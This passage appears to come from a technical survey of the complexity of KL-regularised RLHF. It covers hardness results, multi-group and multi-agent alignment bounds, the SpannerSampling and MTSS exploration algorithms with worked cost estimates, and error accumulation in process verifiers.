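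A simplified construction explains the gap. The hidden state is a single bit, and each observation contains this bit masked by a noisy parity. In regression, the learner can use the label to remove the hidden bit, which leaves a usable parity. If labels are right 75% of the time and δ = 0.01, the parity is right 50.5% of the time. Without labels, the learner has to combine two observations from the same episode so that the hidden bit cancels. Their noise then combines too, and the resulting parity is right only 50.02% of the time. (In episodes this short, random actions already explore reasonably well, so the full proof needs a longer and more complicated MDP.)

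Golowich and colleagues also consider learners that maximise a reward and can call an oracle for the regression problem. If strong pseudorandom permutations exist, then in some block MDPs such a learner needs exponential time unless the oracle is exponentially accurate. Every fixed sequence of actions in these MDPs leads to the same distribution over hidden states, so the learner cannot construct useful labels for the oracle to predict.

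The main difficulty in Theorem 4.1 is also getting informative labels, but it comes from the restriction to proper exploration rather than from hidden states or unknown dynamics.

### When no model in the class is exactly right

The theorems about linear softmax policies assume realisability. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem without rewards in which a similar assumption fails. A learner tries to imitate an unknown policy π* using n texts of H tokens each, sampled from π*. The learner's model class consists of autoregressive linear models, which sample each token from a softmax over scores that are linear in known features.

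If π* belongs to the class, the problem is easy. Gradient ascent on the usual next-token objective runs in polynomial time, and the squared Hellinger distance between the learned model and π* shrinks as d/n. (The Hellinger distance is another measure of how much two distributions differ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learned model's expected reward is lower than that of π* by at most this distance.)

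Otherwise, even the best model in the class has some squared distance from π*, and the learner's own error may be larger by an approximation factor C_apx. How small this factor can be depends on the computation available:

- With unlimited computation, a constant factor is possible. The method that achieves it has to solve a min-max problem over the whole class, which is impractical.
- Next-token prediction with suitable modifications achieves a factor of order H, up to logarithms. In the worst case, no method that minimises a sum of per-token losses can do better than order H.
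- Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the factor to 2^((log H)^(1−c)) for a constant c > 0. Functions of this form grow more slowly than any power of H.

A factor of √H may therefore still be achievable in polynomial time. For texts made from only two distinct tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm with a factor of about H/K for any constant K, so more computation improves accuracy somewhat.

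The factor of H can matter a lot for long texts. If H is 1,000 and the best model has a squared distance of 0.0001, the factor raises this distance to 0.1, and the guaranteed limit on lost reward rises from 0.01 to about 0.32. However, the lower bound for per-token losses doesn't show that an error as large as 0.0001 must grow this way for every such method, because the best model's error in its construction is only 2^−H.

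### Many people and many objectives

The results so far concern a single reward function or a single policy to imitate. Human feedback comes from many people, who may disagree. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, argue that this creates an "alignment trilemma", in which no RLHF procedure can simultaneously represent diverse human values, withstand attacks and changed conditions, and use only polynomially many samples and operations. They claim in the abstract to prove that meeting high standards of both representation and robustness requires a number of operations exponential in the "context dimensionality".

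This is a position paper, and its support for the central claim is much weaker than the word "proof" suggests. It presents the claim as an "Informal Trilemma Statement" and then discusses each trade-off, and its limitations section refers to "complexity sketches".

The definitions also seem too weak for the claim to be true as stated. A policy is ε-representative if the learned reward model estimates its average value to the population to within ε. If individual values lie between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 18,400 people estimates this average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population is. A policy is δ-robust if its average value stays above a threshold V_min for all but a fraction δ of perturbations. A procedure could therefore survey 18,400 people about the reference policy, return that policy unchanged, and satisfy all three definitions whenever the policy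 clears the threshold. A theorem would need a condition on V_min and a definition of representativeness that protects minorities as well as the average.

In the paper, Sahoo and colleagues mention the KL penalty only as background and as one of several design choices that they believe favour majority opinions. Their claimed lower bound does not involve it.

For the KL-regularised objective, serving several groups is in fact not much harder than serving one. Suppose that G groups have linear rewards r_g = ⟨θ_g, φ⟩ and the developer wants the best outcome for the worst-off group:

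max over π of min over g of { E_π[r_g] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) }.

The minimum over groups equals the minimum over weighted averages of their rewards. The expression is concave in π and linear in the weights, so for a finite set of responses a minimax theorem allows swapping the maximum and the minimum. For fixed weights w_g, the closed form gives a maximum of β log Z, where Z is computed with the averaged reward. The solution is therefore the optimal policy for the reward Σ w_g r_g at the minimizing weights, which is again a linear softmax policy, with θ = Σ w_g θ_g. Since β log Z is convex in the weights, finding the minimizing weights is a convex problem with G variables.

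The developer has to collect labels from every group and solve the single-reward problem for several choices of weights. Each problem can take a lot of computation if coverage is poor, but the number of groups doesn't add an exponential factor. This calculation leaves out robustness and assumes that the groups are known and their rewards are linear in the same features.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) analyzes a different problem more rigorously. N agents, some of them human, exchange messages until they approximately agree about M objectives. The framework builds on Scott Aaronson's 2005 result that two rational agents with the same prior beliefs can probably agree to within ε after a number of messages that depends only on ε and the permitted failure probability. Nayebi proves upper and lower bounds on the communication required. The lower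 bound implies that agreement requires a lot of communication when there are very many agents or objectives, even if every agent has unlimited computing power.

Like the coverage lower bound, Nayebi's bound requires no unproved conjecture. But it bounds the communication between agents, not the labels or samples needed to maximise J_β. It is relevant while people still have to agree on how to weight their objectives. Once they have agreed, J_β contains only one combined reward. For example, if HelpSteer's five attributes are each linear in the same features, a fixed weighting of them is also linear, and the theorems for a single reward apply without change.

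### Which results apply to language models

The argument with a known reward applies most directly, because it needs no assumption about features. A prompt can contain a formula, and a model that writes random bits is a valid reference policy. So no general method can optimise J_β in time polynomial in the response length and 1/β, unless RP = NP.

The MDP of Kane and colleagues also resembles text generation, because its transitions are deterministic and its states, like partial responses, are nodes in a tree. But it has no reference policy and no penalty for deviating from one. If the reference policy flips a variable chosen at random from the first violated clause, it follows the random walk in Uwe Schöning's 1999 algorithm for 3-SAT, which reaches a solution j flips away with probability of about 2^−j or more. Since j can be of order v, coverage may be exponentially poor, and a learner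 with enough time to compensate could solve the problem by repeated sampling.

Adding the penalty also changes which functions have to be linear. Foster and colleagues prove that a learner that can return to earlier states is efficient if the KL-regularised value function is linear and the reference policy covers each individual action well. A uniform choice among three actions meets the coverage condition. If the regularised value functions in this MDP were also linear in a moderate number of computable features, with parameters of moderate size, their algorithm would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The hardness theorem therefore doesn't apply to problems that satisfy the regularised linearity assumption.

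The two hardness results no longer apply if the running time may grow with the number of draws a random reference policy needs to find a solution. Theorem 4.1 still applies because it already allows that much time.

The separation between exploration and prediction doesn't transfer to ordinary alignment, where each new token is appended to the text and the transitions are therefore known and deterministic. Foster and colleagues point out that this makes alignment statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit. For block MDPs with deterministic dynamics or a single step, Golowich and colleagues show that reinforcement learning reduces to regression. Neither reduction makes alignment easy. The single-step reduction explores by choosing actions uniformly at random, which is impractical with 10^94 possible responses, and the reduction for deterministic dynamics relies on a small number of hidden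 states. The hardness result may become relevant when a language model acts in an environment that it can't predict, for instance by operating a web browser.

The results on imitation could matter after the reward has been learned. An improper learner may return a sampler that draws and filters many responses for each answer, and a developer might want to train a faster model to imitate it. An autoregressive linear model often can't represent the sampler exactly, because an optimal policy over whole responses need not have that form. More samples don't remove this mismatch, and in the worst case the imitation error grows with the length of the response.

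## Algorithms with guarantees: exploring by filtering the reference model's samples

A proper learner wastes labels because it has to submit whatever responses its policies produce. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm instead draws many responses from the reference policy, examines their features, and requests labels only for those likely to be informative. Its label count is polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε, and its running time is polynomial in those quantities and C_cov. So the lenient version of the question about polynomial complexity has a positive answer, and the dependence on C_cov matches the lower bound for sampling queries.

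The algorithm has a spanner phase, which collects informative labels, and an exploration phase, which refines the reward estimate.

### The spanner phase: labelling only what is new

Only reward differences between responses to the same prompt matter, so the algorithm works with pairs. For two responses y and y′ to a prompt x, let v = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′), so that their rewards differ by ⟨θ*,v⟩. The learner keeps a d × d matrix Σ, which starts as λ times the identity matrix, and adds vvᵀ to it for every pair that it labels. The novelty score of a new pair is

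vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

The score is high when few of the labelled pairs point in the direction of v.

For each prompt, the learner draws at most T_span pairs of responses from the reference policy. As soon as a pair scores above a threshold ν², the learner queries the rewards of both responses, updates Σ and moves to the next prompt. If no pair does, it moves on without querying any rewards.

The earlier example with A, B and C has two features. A has the feature vector (0,0), B has (1,0) and C has (0,1), and their reference probabilities are 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001. With λ = 1 and ν² = 0.25, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the phase might go like this:

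| Pair drawn | v | Novelty score | Labels requested? | Determinant of Σ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | (0, 0) | 0 | no | 1 |
| B and A | (1, 0) | 1 | yes | 2 |
| B and A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | yes | 3 |
| B and A | (1, 0) | 0.33 | yes | 4 |
| B and A | (1, 0) | 0.25 | no | 4 |
| C and A | (0, 1) | 1 | yes | 8 |
| C and B | (−1, 1) | 0.75 | yes | 14 |

After three labelled pairs of B and A, the learner ignores all further ones. It may then draw thousands of pairs before C appears, but it doesn't request labels for them.

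The last column shows why the number of labels stays bounded. Each labelled pair multiplies the determinant of Σ by one plus its novelty score, and so by more than 1 + ν². But the determinant can't grow that fast for long. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so v has length at most 2, and after k labelled pairs the determinant is at most (λ + 4k/d)^d. Therefore

(1 + ν²)^k ≤ (1 + 4k/(dλ))^d.

The left side grows exponentially in k and the right side only polynomially. With the numbers in the example, the inequality fails for k ≥ 40, so the learner labels at most 39 pairs even if it draws a billion. In general, k is at most of order d/ν², up to logarithmic factors.

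The algorithm's actual threshold is much lower than 0.25 because real labels are noisy. A least-squares fit to the labelled pairs has an error of about R_max·√d in the norm defined by Σ. Foster and colleagues set ν to β divided by this error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimated reward difference is then within β of the true one for every pair that scores at most ν². An error of β changes a response's weight in the softmax formula by a factor of at most e. With this threshold, the learner labels at most about d²R_max²/β² pairs.

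Each prompt adds at most one pair, so if there are many more prompts than this bound, the learner finds no new pair for most of them. When T_span draws for a prompt contain no new pair, new pairs probably make up less than about one in T_span draws. The optimal policy can make a response at most C_cov times as likely as the reference policy does. For most prompts, a pair with one response from each policy is therefore new with probability at most about C_cov/T_span. The learner can improve its coverage of good responses with computation alone by raising T_span.

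(A "spanner" in the older literature on linear bandits is a small set of responses that covers every possible response. Foster and colleagues settle for covering what the optimal policy is likely to produce, because uniform coverage would take too much computation.)

### The exploration phase: fit, truncate and sample

The exploration phase consists of T_exp rounds, in each of which the learner does the following:

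1. It fits θ by least squares to the reward differences of all labelled pairs from both phases.
2. It takes a new prompt x and draws one response y′ from the reference policy.
3. It gives each response y an estimated reward relative to y′. This is ⟨θ,v⟩ if the pair's novelty score is at most ν², and 0 otherwise. The scores use the matrix Σ from the end of the spanner phase.
4. It draws a response y with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) times the exponential of this estimate divided by β.
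5. It asks for the rewards of y and y′ and adds the pair to its data.

Foster and colleagues call the distribution in step 4 a truncated softmax policy. Without the cut-off in step 3, it would be an ordinary linear softmax policy. At the end, the algorithm returns one of its T_exp policies at random.

Unlike XPO, which is optimistic about uncertain responses, the learner here disregards its estimate when it is uncertain. This is safe only if the spanner phase has already found the good responses. If the spanner phase had missed C in the example, with β = 0.05, C would keep an estimated reward of 0 relative to A, and the learner would settle on B and fall about 0.16 short of the optimum.

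Step 4 uses a subroutine called SoftmaxSampler, a version of rejection sampling that works when the normalising constant is unknown. Let f(y) be the estimated reward from step 3. The subroutine first draws N responses from the reference policy and averages exp(f(y)/β) over them to get an estimate Ẑ of the constant. It then draws up to N more, accepts each with probability exp(f(y)/β)/(Ẑ·M), and returns the first one accepted. If it accepts none, it returns a sample from the reference policy.

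The subroutine's output has the target distribution, except with probability at most δ, if M is at least four times the largest ratio between the target policy and the reference policy and N = 4M · log(4/δ). The subroutine needs only the weak oracle.

### Why truncation keeps sampling affordable

The number of reference samples that rejection sampling needs depends on the learner's target policy, which has the wrong parameter during learning. C_cov bounds the density ratio only for the optimal policy, and the ratio for another π_θ can be far larger.

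For example, suppose that every response has a reward of 0, and that one of them, D, has a reference probability of one in a million. The optimal policy is then the reference policy, so C_cov is 1. If the learner has no labels in D's direction, it may estimate D's reward as 1. At β = 0.05, the policy π_θ then produces D almost every time, and its ratio to the reference policy at D is about a million. The learner would need around a million draws from the reference policy per sample. With truncation, D's estimated reward becomes 0 and the ratio returns to 1.

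The general argument compares the truncated policy with the optimal one. For a fixed prompt and response y′, a response counts as familiar if its pair with y′ scores at most ν².

- For a familiar response, the estimated reward difference is within β of the truth, so the exponential factor in its weight is at most e times the correct one.
- An unfamiliar response has an estimate of 0, and so the same exponential factor as y′ itself. The optimal policy's ratio for y′ is also at most C_cov.
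- The normalising constant can't be much too small. Familiar responses contribute at least 1/e of their correct amount to it. If the optimal policy produces familiar responses at least half the time, their correct amount is at least half the total.

Together, these bounds limit the truncated policy's ratio to 2e² · C_cov, about 15 times C_cov. The spanner phase makes the condition in the last point hold for nearly all prompts and choices of y′. Foster and colleagues therefore set M to 8e² · C_cov, four times the limit on the ratio.

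Exploration is improper in both phases. In the spanner phase, the learner filters its samples before it submits them for labeling. On the hard formulas behind Theorem 4.1, nearly all pairs consist of two null responses. Their feature difference is zero, so SpannerSampling discards them without requesting labels, while a proper learner that sampled from the reference policy would have to request them. In the exploration phase, the truncated policy isn't a linear softmax policy, because the cut-off isn't a linear function of the features.

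### Theorem 3.1 in numbers

Theorem 3.1 of Foster and colleagues covers the algorithm with suitable values of T_span, T_exp and the number of prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the T_exp policies fall short of the optimum by at most ε on average. Without constants and logarithms, the costs are:

T_data ≈ d² · R_max² / (β · min{ε, β}),

number of prompts ≈ d² · R_max⁴ / (β³ · ε),

T_comp ≈ C_cov · (R_max²/β²) · T_data².

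The minimum in the label count comes from the two phases. After the spanner phase, the estimated reward differences are accurate to within β on familiar pairs. Since the shortfall is at most about the average squared error divided by β, the shortfall after this phase is already about β. To reduce it further, the learner needs about d²R_max²/(βε) labels from the exploration phase. When ε is below β, this is the same fast rate as for KL-UCB.

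For d = 10, R_max = 1 and β = ε = 0.1, the formulas give 10,000 labels, a million prompts and 10^10 · C_cov sampling queries.

Ten thousand labels is a modest dataset, but ten billion samples is a lot for a problem with ten features, and that figure is for perfect coverage (C_cov = 1). At 500 tokens per response, a machine that produces 10,000 tokens a second would take about 16 years to generate them. With a coverage coefficient of 94, as in the first example with A, B and C at β = 0.1, it would take about 1,500 years.

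Almost all of this work happens in the spanner phase, where the learner draws about 10,000 · C_cov pairs for each of a million prompts. The exploration phase takes only about 10,000 · C_cov draws in total. In the spanner phase, the learner stops early on a prompt only when it finds a new pair to label. It labels at most about 10,000 pairs, so it uses all its draws on at least 99% of the prompts.

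Foster and colleagues choose a T_span that is larger than their proof requires by a factor of about d². The proof's bound on the shortfall contains T_span only in a term of about C_cov · R_max²/(β · T_span), which falls to ε when T_span is about C_cov · R_max²/(βε), or 100 · C_cov here. With this smaller value, 10^8 · C_cov sampling queries are enough, and the machine would take about two months with perfect coverage and 15 years with a coefficient of 94.

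Real models have many more than ten features. For the 896 numbers in the hidden state of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same formulas give:

| | d = 10 | d = 896 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward labels | 10,000 | 80 million |
| Prompts | 1 million | 8 billion |
| Sampling queries, as in the theorem | 10^10 · C_cov | 6 × 10^17 · C_cov |
| Sampling queries, with the smaller T_span | 10^8 · C_cov | 8 × 10^11 · C_cov |

The algorithm is impractical with these settings. Even with ten features, perfect coverage and the smaller T_span, it draws 10,000 responses for every label it requests. That much computation may be justified for an expert's verdict on a long proof, but not for a routine rating of helpfulness. The theorem is valuable because it shows that the filter avoids the exponential obstacle that proper methods face. Foster and colleagues leave open how far the polynomial factors can be reduced.

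T_span and M both depend on C_cov, which a developer doesn't know in advance. The ceiling exp(R_max/β) is always a safe substitute, but at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, even if C_cov is actually 94. If the developer uses too small a value, the spanner phase may miss good responses, and the sampler will produce the best responses too rarely.

### The price of each answer

SpannerSampling returns a policy that answers a prompt by drawing a response y′ from the reference policy and then running SoftmaxSampler, which takes about C_cov further draws. Poor coverage therefore increases the computation needed for every answer, as well as for training.

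The hidden constants are large here too. The sampler uses at most 8M · log(4/δ) + 1 draws, with M = 8e² · C_cov. In the worked case, Foster and colleagues' setting for δ is one in 10,000, so the maximum is about 5,000 · C_cov draws per answer, or 470,000 when C_cov is 94. About half of these are used to estimate the normalising constant. Because C_cov is a maximum over all prompts, the sampler uses the same M even for prompts on which the reference policy is already good. A careful implementation could adapt M to the prompt and use far fewer draws, but the theorem wouldn't cover that version without further argument.

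A developer can distil the procedure into a single policy with the imitation step in the proof of Theorem 4.1, which works for any improper output and needs no further labels.

The quality of the copy depends on ε/β. A policy with a shortfall of ε has a KL divergence of ε/β from the optimal policy. The optimal policy is itself a linear softmax policy, so the best linear softmax copy is at least that close to the procedure. In the worked case ε/β is 1, which is too large to guarantee a good copy. With ε = 0.001, the divergence is at most 0.01, but the label count rises to a million and the theorem's number of sampling queries rises to 10^14 · C_cov.

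Even a perfect copy in this class may not reduce the computation needed for each answer, because a developer with only the weak oracle would still need rejection sampling to draw from the copy. To answer with a single draw, the copy would have to be an ordinary autoregressive network, whose imitation error can grow with the length of the response.

### Beyond linear softmax policies

The guarantee relies on linear features in the novelty test, in the least-squares fit and in the proof that truncation works. Foster and colleagues expect it to extend fairly easily to policy classes with bounded eluder dimension. They regard transformers as a harder case, for which the notion of a spanner would have to change.

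A general version of the novelty test already exists in the literature on labels. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* defines the uncertainty of a new pair by looking for two preference models in the class that disagree on it as much as possible while agreeing on the past data. More exactly, it is the largest value of

|P₁(new pair) − P₂(new pair)| / √(λ + Σ (P₁ − P₂)²),

where the sum runs over past pairs. For linear functions, this is essentially the square root of the novelty score, which takes a few matrix operations. For a neural network, the learner would have to search over two sets of weights for every candidate pair, and SpannerSampling tests billions of candidates. So even if the number of labels stays bounded, the filter itself could become the bottleneck.

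*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) bounds the eluder dimension for a richer model than linear rewards, in which the preference between y and y′ depends on φ(y)ᵀΘφ(y′), where Θ is an unknown matrix. This model can represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no reward function can reproduce.

Other extensions change how the learner explores. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) analyses a learner inspired by Thompson sampling, which picks a random hypothesis that fits the data and acts as if it were true. The regret bound grows as √T and allows general classes of value functions and multi-step decisions. For large networks, picking such a hypothesis at random is itself a hard sampling problem.

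*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proposes a method that directs exploration at the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. Its regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or about T^0.52 at β = 0.1, and is polynomial in all the parameters of the model. The bound has little bearing on text, because those parameters include the number of possible responses and the analysis covers a bandit without prompts.

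Regret bounds of this kind limit the number of labels, but they don't show that the learner can carry out each step quickly.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025), the most direct successor of SpannerSampling, applies the novelty score to the hidden states of real transformers. Its method, RepExp, draws a large pool of responses to a prompt. For each response, it averages the last-layer hidden states over the tokens and compresses the result to 512 numbers with a random projection. It picks one response at random, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest novelty score relative to those already chosen. It sends only the chosen responses to the verifier.

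RepExp simplifies the theoretical algorithm by scoring single responses instead of pairs, selecting a fixed number of them instead of applying a threshold, and starting with a new matrix for each prompt. The test takes little computation, since the number of operations needed to update the inverse matrix is proportional to the square of the number of features. Tuyls and colleagues point out that selecting responses this way reduces calls to the verifier but not computation, which is consistent with the trade-off in Theorem 3.1. They support the method with experiments, and the guarantee for linear softmax policies doesn't apply to it.

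For training, they instead use the score to compute a novelty bonus. The learner samples a group of responses from the current model, sends all of them to the verifier, and adds the bonus to each reward. Tuyls and colleagues chose this design because it is more practical and efficient than selecting responses inside the training loop. But it removes the filter that makes SpannerSampling improper. For linear softmax policies, Theorem 4.1 applies to any method that submits every sample from its own policies, whatever bonus it uses. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, so the bonus may still work well in practice.

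### Online DPO, XPO and SpannerSampling compared

With good coverage, online DPO is the natural choice among the three. It is simple, and its final policy needs no rejection sampling if the strong oracle is available. SpannerSampling is useful when C_cov is too large for the number of labels to depend on it, but small enough for the number of samples to. With the known bounds, this range is narrow. Under poor coverage, XPO would be preferable to both if someone could minimise its loss efficiently.

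The table leaves out constants and logarithms and sets R_max to 1.

| | Online DPO | XPO | SpannerSampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward labels | at least C_cov in the worst case | d²/ε² | d²/(β · min{ε, β}) |
| Sampling queries | one per label | one per label, plus any for minimising the loss | C_cov · T_data²/β² |
| Other computation | least squares | non-convex minimisation, not efficient in general | least squares and matrix inversion |
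| Oracle | strong | strong | weak |
| Exploration | proper | proper | improper |
| Draws per answer after training | 1, with the strong oracle | 1, with the strong oracle | about C_cov |

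## Algorithms for token sequences: replacing whole-response coverage by per-token coverage

SpannerSampling treats each response as a single action, so one bad token near the end can waste the whole draw. But a language model writes one token at a time, and a learner can stop it at any point, keep a promising beginning and try again from there. If the learner can recognise promising beginnings, the amount of sampling it needs depends on how rare good tokens are, not on how rare good responses are. Foster and colleagues base a learning algorithm on this idea, but it requires a stronger assumption about the features.

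### Per-token coverage

Write a response as H tokens, y = (a₁, …, a_H). The reference policy gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt and the prefix, meaning the tokens before it, and π_ref(y|x) is the product of these probabilities. The per-token coverage coefficient C_cond is the largest ratio

π*_β(a_h | x, a₁…a_{h−1}) / π_ref(a_h | x, a₁…a_{h−1})

over all prompts, positions, prefixes and next tokens. The ratios along a response multiply, so C_cov is at most C_cond^H.

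C_cov can come close to this limit. Suppose that the reference policy generates 30 random bits, that one string s has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, and that β = 0.04. The optimal policy generates s with probability 0.985, so C_cov is close to 2^30, or about a billion. But C_cond is at most 2, because the reference policy gives each value of a bit probability 1/2, which another policy can at most double. More generally, if the reference policy picks tokens uniformly, C_cond is at most the vocabulary size.

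The gap between the coefficients also depends on β, because C_cov is at most exp(R_max/β), a bound that doesn't rise with the length of the response. With R_max = 1, C_cov can reach 2^30 only if β is below 0.048. So C_cond has an exponential advantage only if β shrinks or the total reward grows as responses get longer.

C_cond can exceed C_cov, although Rohatgi and colleagues state in their work on imperfect process verifiers that it never does. Suppose the reference policy starts with token a or b with equal probability. Every response that starts with a has reward 1. A response that starts with b has reward 1 if its second token is c, which has reference probability 0.001 after b, and reward 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, C_cov is about 2, because about half of the reference policy's responses have reward 1. After b, however, the optimal policy raises the probability of c from 0.001 to 0.957,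 so C_cond is 957. The optimal policy starts with b only about once in a thousand responses, so a definition of C_cond that gave such prefixes less weight would avoid the problem.

### The value of a prefix

Whether a token is good depends on what can follow it. The KL-regularised value function measures this:

Q*_β(x, a₁…a_h) = β log E_ref[exp(r(x,y)/β) | a₁…a_h],

where the reference policy completes the response. For a finished response, the value is simply the reward. For the empty prefix it is β log Z, the optimal value of the whole objective. In between, it is the best that any policy can achieve from that prefix on, after paying the KL penalty for the remaining tokens.

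According to the closed form, the optimal policy produces a prefix with probability π_ref(a₁…a_h|x) · exp(Q*_β(x, a₁…a_h)/β)/Z. Dividing by the same expression for the prefix that is one token shorter gives

π*_β(a_h | x, a₁…a_{h−1}) ∝ π_ref(a_h | x, a₁…a_{h−1}) · exp(Q*_β(x, a₁…a_h)/β).

The optimal policy is therefore a softmax at every token, with the value in place of the reward. A sampler with access to these values can draw a response from the optimal policy by adjusting the probabilities of one token at a time.

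Practical methods already use this formula. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) inverts it for training, defining Q from the policy network and a separate estimate of the prefix's value, so that fitting Q also updates the policy. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) applies the formula during generation, scoring only the k tokens most likely under the base model to limit the number of value estimates.

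### Linear rewards, non-linear values

To learn the values, Foster and colleagues assume a linear form for each token. In an autoregressive linear softmax policy,

π_θ(a_h | x, a₁…a_{h−1}) ∝ π_ref(a_h | x, a₁…a_{h−1}) · exp(⟨θ_h, φ_h(x, a₁…a_h)⟩/β),

with d features and a separate parameter vector θ_h for each position. Unlike the whole-response version, this policy applies its last layer at every token, as a real network does. Autoregressive realisability is the assumption that the optimal policy has this form. Equivalently, for any two next tokens after the same prefix, the difference in Q*_β is linear in the difference of their features.

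A linear reward doesn't guarantee this, as Foster and colleagues prove in Proposition H.1 using two-token responses. In a rescaled version of their example, each token is 0 or 1, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 0.1. The response 10 has reward 1 and the other three have reward 0. The second position has one feature that marks the response 10 and another that marks the other three, so the reward is linear. At the first position, both tokens have the same features.

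| First token | Value Q*_β | Probability under the optimal policy | Probability under any autoregressive linear softmax policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.9999 | 0.5 |

The optimal policy nearly always starts with 1 because only 1 can lead to the reward. A linear policy can't favour 1, since the features don't distinguish the two possible first tokens. Even if it chooses the second token perfectly, it reaches a value of only 0.47, while the optimum is 0.86.

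Adding a feature that identifies the first token would solve the problem here. For longer responses, early features must contain information about everything that may follow, which is a strong requirement.

SpannerSampling doesn't need autoregressive realisability. If the reward is a sum of linear terms, one for each position, the algorithm can treat the whole response as having dH features. It then needs about H² times as many labels as it would with d features, and the amount of sampling it does still grows with C_cov.

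### MTSS: learning backwards and restarting from prefixes

Foster and colleagues call their token-level algorithm MultiTurnSpannerSampling, or MTSS. For each position, it keeps a core set of prefixes paired with next tokens. These pairs serve the same purpose as the labelled pairs in SpannerSampling, and the algorithm chooses them with the same novelty score. Each round has a backward pass and a forward pass.

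The backward pass starts at the last position and ends at the first. At position h, the learner does the following:

1. It takes each entry in the core set and restarts the model from that prefix.
2. It writes two completions. One begins with the entry's own token and the other with a fixed "anchor" token. The policies that the learner has just fitted for the later positions write the rest.
3. It asks for the reward of both completed responses, subtracts β times the log-ratios of the later tokens from each, and takes the difference.
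4. It repeats this many times and fits θ_h by least squares, so that ⟨θ_h, ·⟩ predicts the differences from the features.

The order matters because the value of a token depends on how well the policy continues after it. Nothing follows the last position, so the learner can estimate the reward there directly. The learner uses differences because only the differences are linear under autoregressive realisability.

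In the forward pass, the learner looks for situations that its core sets don't yet cover. For each position, it restarts from the prompt and from all the core-set entries at earlier positions, and generates tokens with the current policies up to that position. There it draws many alternative tokens from the reference policy. It adds the most novel pair it finds to the core set.

As in SpannerSampling, the number of novel pairs is limited. After on the order of dH² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one round has occurred in which even the most novel pair at every position is familiar. The algorithm returns the policies from such a round.

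The learner applies SpannerSampling's truncation and rejection sampling to one token at a time, so the number of draws per token is polynomial in C_cond. The search for novel tokens takes a similar number of draws.

The KL penalty keeps errors from building up in the backward pass. The completions come from the learner's current policies rather than the optimal policy, so the differences in step 3 are not exactly linear in the features. If every position doubled the errors of the positions after it, an error at the end would grow a billionfold over 30 tokens. With the penalty, a small error η in the later value estimates lowers the value of the resulting policy by only about η²/(2β), as with the fast rates for label counts. Foster and colleagues identify this as the main insight of the proof.

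### What the extra structure achieves

In the 30-bit example, the savings come from checking each bit as it is drawn. Give each prefix a single feature, equal to 1 if the prefix agrees with s so far and 0 otherwise. The value of a correct prefix rises from 0.20 after one bit to 1 after the last, and the value of an incorrect prefix is 0, so autoregressive realisability holds. A learner that knows what the feature means draws first bits until it finds one with feature 1, which takes two draws on average. It then continues from that bit, finds the second in the same way, and has the whole string after about 60 draws. A learner that can only check complete strings needs about a billion draws.

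Both learners have the same reward and reference policy, and differ only in their information about unfinished responses. The coverage lower bound for whole responses therefore still holds. It does not apply to MTSS because, unlike the learner in that bound, MTSS has features for every prefix, values that are linear in those features, and the ability to restart from a prefix.

Restarting a language model is easy because it only requires feeding the prefix back in, but good features are harder to find. In the earlier example with a 3-SAT formula as the prompt, C_cond is at most 2, so no features that are quick to compute can meet all the conditions in general unless RP = NP.

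By Theorem 5.1, under autoregressive realisability with parameter vectors of length at most B, MTSS returns a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of labels is polynomial in d, H, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ), and the number of token draws is polynomial in C_cond and the number of labels. The detailed version of the theorem also requires ε ≤ β²/4, so a small β requires high accuracy.

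Foster and colleagues call the theorem a "proof-of-concept", and their settings show why. Without constants and logarithms, the settings imply about

d⁴ · H⁹ · B⁴ / ε

labels. For the 30-bit problem with d = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.0004, that is about 5 × 10^20. There are only a billion possible strings, so the learner could label each one hundreds of billions of times. The advantage over brute force appears only for much longer responses. Foster and colleagues expect that a more careful analysis would reduce these powers.

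Under the same assumptions, the theorem also holds for Markov decision processes with random, unknown transitions. An "action" can also be a longer piece of text, such as one lemma in a proof. This reduces the number of steps but makes each good action rarer. If the learner in the 30-bit example chooses ten bits at a time, there are three steps, but C_cond rises to about 1,000 and the search takes about 3,000 draws of ten bits each. With long pieces, uniform guessing would almost never find a good one, so the base model has to produce good pieces reasonably often.

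### Errors in a process verifier

MTSS learns the values and the policy together. Many practical systems instead train a process verifier and use its scores to guide generation. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how much harm the verifier's errors do. They work with V = exp(Q*_β/β), the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions. With the exact V, a sampler that adjusts one token at a time runs in time about C_cond · H.

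With an approximate V, small errors can accumulate. In one example, the reference policy picks each token uniformly from a, b and c, and the target is a uniformly random string of a's and b's. Suppose the verifier overvalues every prefix that ends in a by 10%. The sampler then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After 400 tokens, the total variation distance between its output and the target (the largest difference in the probability of any event) is about 0.37. After 10,000 tokens it is about 0.98, so the two distributions hardly overlap.

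A verifier's scores can also reflect mistakes too late. For example, if the reference policy writes random bits, the reward is the share of ones, and β = 1/H, then the optimal policy writes a 1 about 73% of the time. A verifier whose score always ignores the latest bit gives both choices for that bit the same score. The sampler therefore reproduces the reference policy, and its KL-regularized reward is 0.12 below the optimum, even though every score is within a factor of two of the correct one.

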